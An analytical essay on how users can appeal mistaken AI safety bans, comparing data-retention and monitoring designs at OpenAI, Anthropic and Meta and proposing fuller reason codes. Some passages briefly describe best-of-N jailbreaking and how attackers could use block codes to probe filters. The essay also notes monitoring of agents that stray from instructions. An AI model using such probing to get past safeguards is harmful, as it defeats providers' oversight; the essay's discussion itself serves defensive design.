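The share of bans that people appealed, 3.5%, is even further from an error rate, because it doesn't measure whether the bans were wrong. None of the three figures is a false positive rate in the usual sense, which is the share of *honest accounts* that a system wrongly flags. Calculating that would also require the total number of honest accounts.

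A provider that can read the content could directly measure how often its bans are mistaken. It would draw a random sample of bans, including ones nobody appealed, and have careful reviewers judge each case afresh. If they found 30 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the estimated error rate would be 3%, give or take about one percentage point.

People who are content with a decision rarely write about it, so users' complaints can't fill this gap, but they do describe what it is like to appeal. The father of one of No AI Lockout's founders, a paying Claude user, spent three to four weeks appealing. The final reply cited a violation of the Usage Policy without specifying which part, and he could no longer open his old conversations. *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026) describes an OpenAI customer who had appealed and received no response.

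In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a forum user called alpinisme says that about 70 colleagues at an agricultural technology company woke up to find their Claude accounts suspended. Each email offered a form for an individual appeal, so alpinisme first tried to remember what they personally had done wrong. The colleagues realised that the whole organisation had lost access only after they talked to each other. If this account is accurate, Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by saying in the email that the suspension covered the whole organisation, which would not have required reading any prompts.

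### Which lessons carry over to private services

Several of these failures would be just as easy to fix on a private service. A company can tell people which rule it applied and whether it has suspended one person or seventy. It can also test that a successful appeal lifts the ban, which did not happen at Discord. Google's text-message check also works without access to content, since it helps to establish who controls an account.

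A structured appeal form would be even more useful on a private service, where the customer's answers may be most of the evidence the reviewer has. It would need different questions from AppealMod's. For a security firm, the form could ask who authorised the work, when it took place and who else had access to the account. It should also let the customer say that the classifier was wrong.

The friction may not work the same way in a private appeal, however. AppealMod took people five minutes, which honest users could easily spare. A private appeal might require logs, contracts and a client's permission to share them. An honest firm with strict confidentiality terms could give up, while a criminal with forged papers carries on. A provider could reduce this risk by first asking for facts that are easy to share and requesting confidential material only if those don't settle the matter.

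Reddit's moderators could also check what people told them by looking through a banned user's posting history for signs of trolling, but they still complained that they had very little to go on. A provider that keeps no prompts has even less, and some disputes can't be decided without the content. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, ruled on only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube cases because YouTube sent it no content, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*.

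Shared errors would also be harder to find. Discord's users could post their chessboards and see what they had in common, but business customers can't do that with confidential prompts. A provider that receives only "cyber abuse, high severity" can't see the resemblance either. It can watch for a sudden rise in flags after a classifier update, but an error present from the start causes no such rise, and the provider may mistake the steady false flags for the normal level of misuse.

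Private customers also lose much of the help that publicity gave people in 2026. A journalist can look at an English teacher's Instagram page and judge whether it seems fraudulent, but a penetration tester can't publish the prompts from a hospital job, and without them an outsider has little reason to believe the tester over the provider. A large customer may be able to call an account manager, but a two-person firm probably can't. The formal appeal therefore has to be more reliable on a private service than it has been on social networks, because customers have less to fall back on when it fails.

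Measuring the classifier's errors is also harder, because a provider can't draw a random sample of prompts it never kept. It could ask a random sample of suspended customers to share their logs, but customers with something to hide would be more likely to refuse. The logs it received would make the classifier look worse than it is, and the provider couldn't tell by how much.

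## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta can still see

A reviewer's evidence depends on who keeps the text after it is flagged. OpenAI offers a system in which the customer keeps the text and OpenAI's staff see only a label. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it store 30 days of text, but it has since started letting some of them hold the data themselves. Meta has built a private chat in which nobody has the text afterwards unless the user saved it.

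### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's older checks for ZDR customers assess each exchange separately, so they can fail to catch misuse spread over several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could be ordinary research, but together they may point to an attack.

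A set of conversations that looks like an attack may also come from an authorised penetration test, which can follow the same steps. Reading the conversations together would help the tester if one of them mentions the client's permission. Otherwise, it could make honest security work look more criminal than any single request did.

A system can link two conversations only if it remembers something about the earlier one, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI puts most of that memory in the customer's own storage. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide, gives the steps:

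1. A classifier refers an exchange for closer checking, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. OpenAI's software encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's cloud storage.
3. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.

If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI cannot decrypt the record with its key alone. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. When they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI's staff get the safety signal, which they use to decide whether to act against the account.

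For an appeal, this is better than ZDR without any stored record. Even if the security firm testing the hospital's network never set its software to save anything, it would still have the exchange that the classifier referred. A reviewer might also be able to use OpenAI's index to ask for particular records instead of the firm's whole log. But the firm could still lack the exchanges that would help it most. If the tester described the hospital's permission in a message that no classifier referred and no sampling rule picked, the system would not have stored it. If the appeal takes more than 30 days, the record will expire before the ruling unless the firm makes a copy.

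Customers can share material when they appeal, but in its general policy OpenAI says only that it "may reassess" a decision in light of what the user adds. That is a weak promise when the customer's submission is the only readable evidence, because OpenAI doesn't commit to opening the material or replying by a certain date.

OpenAI began introducing the system in phases on September 22, according to Convective. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* repeats this. By late November, OpenAI's documentation cited a technical white paper and offered the system to ZDR customers who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. The Next Web had pointed out in August that outsiders could not check OpenAI's central claim, that the system finds patterns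 across conversations without OpenAI staff reading them, unless the company published such a paper. A white paper lets outsiders examine the design, but they would need an audit or remote attestation to know that the running service follows it.

The documentation also allows OpenAI to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer on particular models after notifying the customer in writing. Under an arrangement called Private Retention, OpenAI then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and staff review them only if the law requires it. Under another arrangement, Safety Retention, staff may read content that the classifiers flag as a possible violation. OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for when it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

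An honest customer with repeated false positives could conceivably end up under Safety Retention. Its next appeal would be easier to decide, because the reviewer could open the flagged conversation. But the customer would lose the privacy it signed up for, and the new logs would not contain the conversations behind the earlier flags.

People on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans cannot use any of this, and Axios reports that their data settings stay the same. The exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material also remains, because the law requires OpenAI to report such material. A reviewer could still look at a clinic's medical photograph that the scanner mistook for abuse.

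### Anthropic's 30-day rule

From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required that prompts and responses for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, be kept for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models. Anthropic already kept this data for its consumer plans, so the change affected organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists several kinds of attack as reasons for retaining data. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. State-sponsored espionage and data extortion may also be detectable only by looking across many requests. Anthropic later added the theft of customers' credentials, which it says is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

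By default, nobody at Anthropic can read a retained conversation. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access, and the reviewers cannot suppress its entries. Some customers can add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access to their data. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

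Human review can help a wrongly flagged customer, because the reviewer can open the conversation, see that it concerns an authorised test and drop the matter, perhaps before the customer notices. But the same flag allows a stranger to read the conversation and can extend its storage beyond the 30 days, so among honest customers, those the classifier misjudges lose the most privacy. Those eligible to see the access log could learn from it that somebody had looked, but not whether that person understood what they read.

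Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it predicted "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies such as Microsoft restricted internal use of the models. Financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had trouble adopting them at all.

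A company that lets a new vendor hold its sensitive data may have to notify its customers and rewrite contracts. Many companies also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that the companies objected only to who did the reviewing. They already had staff with the clearance and training to read this material. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal saw OpenAI's August preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

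### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic changed course at the start of September and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the data used for monitoring in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

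A customer has to ask separately for storage in its own cloud, the use of its own keys and fully automated review. If a company moved its logs but did not choose fully automated review, Anthropic's staff could presumably still look at some of its flagged content.

How long the evidence lasts is less clear under Anthropic's system than under OpenAI's. The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies, while Help Net Security notes that Anthropic does not say how long the monitoring window is. If a customer could set a very short retention period, it might satisfy its privacy lawyers but have no evidence left for an appeal.

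The 30-day requirement remains the default, despite the headline on Willing's article. In late November, Anthropic applied it to every model on its list of covered models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it had added on November 9. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with ZDR, but only for their own internal business applications, which may exclude a security firm's work for clients. Anthropic can change or withdraw this option, including in response to misuse.

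The temporary option is meant to last until EFS is ready for those customers. Anthropic is introducing EFS in phases. Organisations apply through a form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page, but completing it does not guarantee access.

Neither the EFS announcement nor the list of covered models mentions appeals. Anthropic's usage rules, classifiers and enforcement still apply to customers with temporary ZDR, so a wrongly suspended organisation would presumably use the ordinary "Request a review" button. What Anthropic's reviewer would find under EFS is unclear. Anthropic says flags go to the customer, but its announcement does not specify what signal, if any, its own staff receive. OpenAI says its staff receive a category and a severity.

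Who decides an appeal depends on Anthropic's role after a flag. If its staff receive nothing and leave the matter to the customer, a wrongly flagged employee has to persuade their employer, who can read the conversation. If Anthropic can suspend the whole organisation over a flag, its reviewer will depend on the organisation for evidence, as OpenAI's reviewer does.

Leaving customers to review flags works for a bank, whose security team can investigate a programmer it has never met, but in a two-person firm the person who reads the alert may be the one who caused it. Help Net Security points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves, and that the more than 100 companies that advised Anthropic on the design were a self-selected group of large buyers. The system may therefore work worst for the firms that a mistaken suspension would hurt most.

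### Meta's Incognito Chat

On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its chatbot in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app without Meta being able to read the conversation. Unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic systems, it is for consumers. It runs on Private Processing, an enclave system that Meta first used for tasks such as summarising WhatsApp messages.

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) explains how a request reaches the enclave. The user's phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user. The phone then connects through another company's relay, which can see who is connecting but not what they send. Meta receives the encrypted message without the user's internet address.

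The phone checks the enclave's attestation against a public log of approved software, which Cloudflare currently hosts. It then encrypts the prompt with a temporary key that only the phone and the enclave have. The enclave has no lasting storage, and the chat disappears when the user leaves it.

Meta can still block requests, but the blocking happens inside the enclave. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) describes two layers of moderation. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers can block requests the model would have answered. The user gets the refusal, but Meta's systems outside the enclave receive neither the prompt nor the classifier's result. Repeated attempts to get around the safeguards can lead to a temporary block, which Christakis and Swire say the enclave could also impose without showing Meta the conversation.

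Meta also designed the system to hide indirect clues. Its staff cannot see how much data passes between the software that coordinates a request and the classifiers, because a change in the amount might reveal a classifier's verdict. Some logs do leave the enclave, since engineers need to know when a service is failing. Meta says it filters them so that only approved entries, such as error messages, get out.

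A person at Meta can read an exchange only if the user reports it. Reporting sends that exchange to Meta, much as reporting an ordinary WhatsApp message does.

Christakis and Swire summarise two security firms' reviews of Private Processing. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious. One could have let a malicious hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines on a server, read the enclave's memory by giving it false information about the hardware. Meta fixed all eight before putting the system into production. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the message-summarising service and confirmed from the source code that the service kept nothing between requests. NCC Group also warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not combining what they know.

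Both firms reported before Meta announced Incognito Chat, so their findings are better evidence about the underlying system than about the new product. The serious flaws show that Meta's inability to read a chat depends on getting many details right. Meta also acknowledges hardware limits in its white paper. AMD does not promise protection against certain side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as a program's use of memory. The Nvidia chips do not encrypt their own memory or the links between chips, although Meta thinks an attacker would find the data hard to intercept.

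### What a user could appeal when nobody keeps the chat

Suppose a cleaner asks Incognito Chat which household products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and a classifier refuses the question as a request for a weapon. While the chat is open, the cleaner may be able to report the exchange and let somebody at Meta read it, but nobody has to decide whether the refusal was right. After the cleaner leaves the chat, a screenshot may be the only evidence, and Meta has no original to compare it with.

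Users may be able to get a better record from the app. Meta said in 2025 that it would offer a report logging the user's requests, the data they shared and the details of the secure session, and its current white paper has a section on these reports. If the reports cover Incognito Chat and the user saves one in time, it could help support a complaint.

The cleaner has little need for an appeal, though. Meta never learns of the refusal, so the refusal cannot count towards closing the account. The cleaner can reword the question or ask another chatbot. A long block on further chats would be more serious, and the user would then need a way to contest it.

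An ordinary temporary chat can leave a user worse off. Christakis and Swire note that ChatGPT's temporary chats stay out of the user's history, but OpenAI receives them as readable text and can keep them for up to 30 days. If OpenAI banned a user because of such a chat, its reviewer could read the conversation, but the user would have no copy.

Incognito Chat makes it harder to find errors that affect many people. If a faulty classifier refused every question about cleaning products, thousands of users might give up on the service, and Meta could not count the refusals. Christakis and Swire argue that accountability therefore has to move to the design stage, when the company decides what its classifiers should block. Researchers could also run harmless test prompts through the same software. Meta has promised to make the enclave's program available to them, which would help if they also get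 the classifiers.

The company may have little incentive to look for such errors. Christakis and Swire describe recent lawsuits in which people argue that chatbot companies knew, or should have known, about a danger and failed to act. A company that monitors its users closely creates evidence for such claims. If it cannot read their chats, it has less knowledge that could be used against it, but an appeals process that invited users to send in their conversations would give it some of that knowledge.

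### Should the provider keep the text?

Anthropic's main argument for retention was that it needed the text to detect attacks spread over many requests. Its later design weakens that argument, because under EFS automated systems can search for such patterns while the customer holds the data. OpenAI's system does the same. It is still unclear whether either system catches as much misuse as a provider can with its own readable logs.

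The argument that a person needs to see the content to judge a flag is stronger. Anthropic accepts in its EFS announcement that human reviewers are useful for confirming misuse and clearing false positives. Microsoft has warned Azure OpenAI customers that detection may be less accurate without human review. It also tells them to be ready to respond to notices of possible abuse to avoid a service interruption.

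The security firm could easily miss that chance. A reviewer with a readable log might clear the flag before anyone suspends the account, but if the provider has only a label, someone at the firm has to notice the alert, find the record and ask the hospital for permission to share it, perhaps over a weekend. OpenAI could reduce this disadvantage by giving customers time to answer an alert before suspending them, at least when waiting would not be dangerous.

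Investigators want the text partly because an attacker who works through accounts at several companies leaves some of the evidence with each, so no single customer can see the whole pattern. Customer-held storage also works much better when the culprit is a thief or a rogue employee than when it is the customer, because a criminal business has no reason to hand over its prompts and may try to delete them. OpenAI's index might then show that a record was missing, but not what it contained.

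However, many organisations cannot let an AI company keep their data at all. If a provider has no readable copy, hackers cannot steal one from it and a court cannot make it produce one. A customer that holds the evidence may also find it easier to prepare its case. With the full alert and the stored exchange, the security firm can work out which request caused the problem and address it, whereas a firm with no logs may have to guess what Anthropic's reviewer has read.

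Gogia described the disagreement in August, before Anthropic announced EFS. Gogia said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Gogia considered OpenAI's system feasible but said verification is difficult, and that zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer without reducing it.

An organisation with trained staff and good records is therefore probably better off holding the evidence itself. It can investigate a flag without exposing its clients' secrets and disclose only what the appeal requires. A small firm with neither may get more mistakes corrected under Anthropic's default, though its clients may not allow the loss of privacy.

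In the summary of the talk for the USENIX Security 2026 conference, Tetali lists both software updates and appeals among the challenges of such systems. An update can complicate an appeal. If OpenAI replaces a classifier after it flags a text but before the appeal is reviewed, running the text through the new version may not show why the old one flagged it.

The table compares what each side has after a flag, before the customer shares anything. The EFS column assumes the customer has chosen all three privacy options.

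| | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: 30-day default | Anthropic: EFS | Meta: Incognito Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Eligible API customers | Business customers using covered models | Eligible organisations, in phases | Users of WhatsApp and the Meta AI app |
| Where the text is | Customer's cloud storage | Anthropic's systems or the cloud platform's | Customer's cloud storage | Nowhere, unless the user saved or reported it |
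| How long it lasts | 30 days | 30 days, or longer if flagged | Customer's own policy, according to The Stack | Until the chat ends |
| What the provider's staff have | Category, severity and an index of records | The flagged text, for approved reviewers | No text; other signals unspecified | Neither the text nor the classifier's result |
| What the customer or user has | Full alert and the stored exchange | Their own logs, if they kept any | The flag and the stored data | The refusal, while the chat is open |
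| What an appeal reviewer can read | Whatever the customer shares | The flagged conversation | Whatever the customer shares | Whatever the user reports |

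## Reason codes

A *reason code* is a standard label for the rule or category that led to a block. The classifier assigns the label while processing the text, and the provider's software sends it to the user. Nobody has to open the prompt afterwards, so a service can give a reason even if it deletes the text a second later.

A user who receives the label "cyber" can look for the request that probably caused the block and decide what to say about it in an appeal. The label doesn't show whether the classifier was right, because the same program produces both the label and the block. If the classifier mistakes a recruiter's pile of CVs for an attack, the user will still see the label "cyber".

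### What the AI interfaces return

When a company builds a product on the Claude or GPT API, its software receives the reason code in a data field, and the company decides what its users see.

Every completed response from Claude's API includes a stop reason, which takes one of seven values listed in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*. If a safety classifier stopped the response, the value is "refusal". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives five categories for refusals: cyber harm, biological harm, work on competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and "general harms" for other parts of the usage policy. If a refusal fits none of these, the category is empty. Anthropic also sends a one-sentence explanation, but the one for cyber harm, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm", adds almost nothing to the category.

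Developers can easily miss these codes. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a company that monitors only its error rate won't notice a refusal, because Anthropic sends it as a successful response. When Claude itself declines a request, the refusal is ordinary text with no code.

A customer can have the API rerun refused requests on another model. The response includes the name of the model that answered and a marker where it took over. In the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, this marker identified both models but did not include the reason for the switch. In the current version, it also includes the refusal category. For about an hour after a switch, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute without a new marker, so the developer has to check the model name and usage record to detect this. In Claude's own apps, the user sees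 a notice and a label on the answer.

The category can also affect the bill. Since June, Anthropic has charged for some early refusals, including those in biology, so a biologist whose harmless request triggers one is still charged.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that most customers get the error code "cyber_policy" when OpenAI has temporarily revoked their access to a model. A ZDR customer can also get it because a classifier flagged one request, so that customer can't tell from the code alone whether it has lost one answer or a week's access.

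Developers can give each of their users a *safety identifier*, a stable pseudonym that lets OpenAI restrict one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI blocks a GPT-5 user's identifier when it is highly confident that the user has violated its policies. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock identifiers, so the block is permanent in practice. The error message, "identifier blocked", is clear but of little use to someone blocked by mistake.

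Other messages have no category. In *Just trying to help report errors*, a newcomer to OpenAI's image model describes receiving a message with a request ID and the address of a help site, but finding no form there for reporting the error.

OpenAI provides a fuller record for a different check, which looks for AI agents that stray from their instructions. Developers can retrieve an alert with the time, model, request ID and one of four types, such as a possibly unintended data transfer. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* shows that the written reason is empty for ZDR requests, but those customers lose little because OpenAI derives the reason from the type. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that a flag does not establish a violation. The alerts concern the agent's behaviour, not the user's, but the same format would suit a misuse block.

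The most detailed codes come from filters that customers can adjust themselves. They need the detail to choose their settings.

| Interface | Label for a block | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | One of five categories, or none | No |
| OpenAI API, cybersecurity | One code for all cases | No |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, adjustable filters | Four harm categories | Yes, with a separate probability |
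| Gemini Interactions API | One of four codes; "safety" covers several harms | No |
| Microsoft Foundry (classic) | Four harm categories, plus yes/no flags | Yes |

The two Gemini rows come from Google's *Safety and content filters* and Google's *Safety settings*, and the last from Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*.

None of these codes identifies the passage that triggered the block. This is a serious gap because the passage may be in a file or search result that the user never read. The codes don't quote the rule either, so the user has to search the usage policy and guess which clause applies.

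The classifier's version is usually missing too. Google's adjustable filters are an exception. Google does not update them after releasing a model, so the model's name also identifies the filter's version. Anthropic is working on including "account trust signals" in its checks, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. The same words could then pass from one account and fail from another, and the category wouldn't show why.

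Users have to fill some of these gaps themselves. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks people who report a mistaken block for the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID and a redacted description of the task. Those details may allow the company's staff to find the event without the prompt, but they would still have to rely on the user's account of the task.

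### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. The regulation includes a sample form with reasons such as "length of employment". A lender can't simply cite its internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

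A lender that uses a score must therefore derive reasons from it. The official commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of employment, where the average is 25, and 30 points for income, where the average is 32. The applicant is 15 points short on employment and two short on income, so the lender reports length of employment as the reason. The commentary also allows a comparison with all applicants, which could produce a different reason from the same score.

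As lenders adopted more complicated models, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules, issued two circulars against generic reasons. In 2022, it said that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use a complex algorithm. In 2023, it said that they must not pick the closest reason on the sample form if it wasn't the real one. For example, if an algorithm rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

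The CFPB has since withdrawn both. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) reports that the bureau withdrew 67 documents, effective May 12, 2025. Forvis Mazars (2025) lists the 2023 circular among them, and America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* lists the one on complex algorithms. The bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The law firm Steptoe notes that many of the withdrawn documents interpreted the Act or Regulation B. The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretations but did not repeal the Act or the regulation.

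None of this applies to safety blocks, but it offers a useful standard. An applicant given the reason "length of employment" can check it against their own records without seeing the lender's model. A security firm told "could enable cyber harm" has nothing comparable to check. If the reason were "exploit code, with no mention of the system owner's permission", the firm could reread its prompt and produce the permission.

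The reason for a decision is harder to identify with a text classifier than with a traditional credit score. The classifier may have no short list of factors to compare, and software that tries to find the passage that caused a block can pick the wrong one. A provider should therefore test whether the reasons it gives are accurate, as well as whether its blocks are correct.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

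The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a *statement of reasons* for a restriction. Online platforms, other than small ones, must also send these statements to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. They fill in standard fields, which include:

- the restriction and its dates
- the category and type of content
- whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's own terms, and which law or term
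- the facts behind the decision, in free text
- whether software found the content, and whether software made the decision

The database doesn't contain the posts, and the entries must not include personal data. A researcher who uses it is in much the same position as an AI provider that has only a safety signal.

Researchers have found large gaps in how platforms fill it in. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2024), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, analysed 156 million entries from two months. One of the main grounds was that the content fell outside the scope of the platform's service, from which an outsider can learn very little. Most of the decisions relied on automation, but X reported using none.

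*Auditing Self-reported Moderation Actions by Social Media* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) compared 353 million entries from the database's first 100 days, covering the eight largest social media platforms, with the platforms' own transparency reports. It found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, that X's data was the worst, and that the fields did not always fit what platforms needed to report. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million entries from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion.

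All three studies cover the database's first months, and platforms may have improved since. The researchers also couldn't judge whether any single decision was right, because they didn't have the posts. But they could find contradictions between two sets of figures, and the same kind of check would work for a private AI service. If a provider published its blocks and reversals by reason code, outsiders could see that one code had ten times the reversals of the others, or that "general harms" made up half the total.

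### Do explanations help?

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used regression models to relate removal explanations to users' later behavior in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who had received explanations had lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for automated reason codes.

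The study was observational, however. Moderators chose when to explain, and communities that explain their decisions may differ in other ways that affect removals. Removals are also a poor measure of whether explanations correct mistakes. If a filter wrongly removes every post with a certain harmless word, users who learn to avoid the word will have fewer removals, even though the filter still makes the same mistake.

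The same group surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*). Of these, 37% did not understand why, and only 18% thought the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to consider posting again.

More detail can reduce people's trust. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) describes an experiment in which 103 students in an online course graded one another's work. Students whose grade was lower than they expected trusted the grading system less, unless they got an explanation of how it worked. When the explanation also included the raw grades behind the calculation, their trust fell again.

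That loss of trust may not be bad for an appeal, because a wrongly blocked customer needs to find the mistake, and the details that make them doubt the system may be the ones that reveal it. None of these studies measured whether fuller reasons get more wrong decisions reversed. An AI provider could test this by giving a fuller code to a random subset of suspended customers and having a second reviewer, who doesn't know which code each customer got, check the results.

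### What finer codes give away

Everyone who gets blocked receives the code, including people testing the filter to find out what it misses. They already learn whether each attempt succeeded. With a category, they also learn which check they set off, and with a numerical score, they could learn whether they were getting closer to the threshold.

A provider has good reason to withhold a request's score, because an honest security firm gains almost nothing from learning that its request scored 0.87. The provider has much less reason to withhold the text of the rule, which is usually public already. Deciding whether to reveal the marked passage is hardest, because the passage would greatly help both the honest firm and the attacker.

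A provider can give fuller reasons for a suspension than for a single refusal, because a suspended account can't keep repeating a request and comparing the codes. An attacker with spare accounts would still learn something. Anthropic charges for some refusals, which is another way to discourage probing and doesn't require hiding the reason.

Anthropic already gives detailed help for one category, requests that look like attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Its documentation describes common innocent causes, suggests where the triggering wording might be, and points to a supported way to get a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic can be this specific because the developer has a permitted way to get much the same result. An authorised penetration tester has no such alternative unless the provider has approved the work.

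### How much a label reveals to the provider

On an operator-blind service, a finer code has another cost. Each extra distinction tells the provider more about the text.

If each alert names one of 8 categories and one of 4 severities, there are 32 possible alerts, so an alert carries at most 5 bits of information on average (log₂ 32 = 5). A prompt of 1,000 plain English characters takes up 8,000 bits in ordinary storage, so nobody could reconstruct it from the alert.

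The average information per alert is lower if some values are more common than others. If 90% of alerts have the same value and the other 31 values share the rest equally, the average falls to just under 1 bit. But information accumulates across alerts, so 200 alerts could reveal up to 1,000 bits about a customer. The times of the alerts might also show when a project started and who was working at the weekend.

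Existing codes can be larger than the one in this example. Microsoft returns one of four severities for each of four categories, giving 4⁴ = 256 combinations, or up to 8 bits, not counting the yes/no flags. Google returns one of four probability levels and one of four severity levels for each of its four categories, giving 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, or up to 16 bits. The scores in its sample output have eight decimal places and could carry far more. These codes go to the customer, and would be a privacy problem only if the provider's staff also received them.

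Counting bits doesn't measure how sensitive the information is. If an alert for an identifiable employee reads "self-harm, high", the label takes up only 5 bits but may disclose the most private fact in the conversation. Someone at the AI company could then learn that fact without reading the prompt.

The label may also be wrong about the person. *Azure OpenAI* (Müller, 2025) describes a transcription tool for psychologists whose clinical notes kept setting off Microsoft's self-harm filter. The notes recorded assessments of patients, but an alert stored under a psychologist's name could wrongly suggest that the psychologist had expressed an intention to self-harm.

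The provider may keep such a label after the text is gone. OpenAI describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content. In its ZDR terms, it promises to keep "customer content" out of the monitoring logs, but it does not expressly promise the same for the labels.

### A fuller code for the user

The provider and the user can receive different codes. The user already has the prompt, so a detailed reason reveals little to them about its contents. The provider needs only enough information to decide whether to act. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already splits its alerts this way.

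If a provider divided each of the 8 categories into 6 specific rules, the user's code would have 8 × 6 × 4 = 192 possible values, or about 7.6 bits. The provider's code would still have 32. A user who appealed could choose to disclose the specific rule.

This protects privacy but doesn't stop probing, because an attacker is also a user. But on a business account, the "customer" who receives the full alert may be an employer, and an employee might mind their manager seeing "self-harm" far more than an AI company seeing it. A provider could show that code only to the person who typed the prompt and report it to everyone else as "other". "Other" would be a poor reason for suspending anyone, but a person in distress is rarely misusing the service.

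### A notice for the security firm

If the suspended security firm in the hospital case receives only the label "cyber abuse, high severity", it can't tell whether it is accused of writing attack code at all or of writing it without permission. A better notice might contain these seven lines, in which the rule and the numbers are invented.

| | Line of the notice | What the firm can answer |
|---|---|---|
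| 1 | We suspended your whole organisation at 14:20 UTC on December 2. | That everyone was involved: it can show that one employee or one key sent the request |
| 2 | Reason: cyber abuse, high severity. Code C-4: exploit code, with no mention of the system owner's permission. | That nobody authorised the attack: it can send the contract and the hospital's letter |
| 3 | Rule: "Do not attack a system without its owner's permission." | That the work broke the rule: it can argue that authorised testing is allowed |
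| 4 | Request 7F31, sent at 14:06 UTC with the key ending 52Q. | That the firm sent it: it can report a stolen key |
| 5 | Your copy of the alert marks the passage. Our staff cannot see it. | That the tester asked for an attack: it can show that the words came from a file |
| 6 | Classifier version 8.3 made the decision. It counted two earlier flags, from November 9 and 20. | That there is a pattern of misuse: it can contest each flag, or ask whether this version is faulty |
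| 7 | Appeal by December 16. A reviewer who can restore access and delete the flags will reply within two working days. Do not send the prompt unless we ask for it. | No charge, but the firm knows when to expect a decision and what to hold back |

Software on the customer's side would add code C-4 and lines 3 and 5. The provider's staff could write the rest from the records they have.

Line 2 matters most to this firm because it identifies the missing fact. The tester may not have thought to mention the hospital's permission, and the firm can now supply that fact without revealing anything about the hospital's servers. If the hospital allows it, the firm can send the letter the same afternoon.

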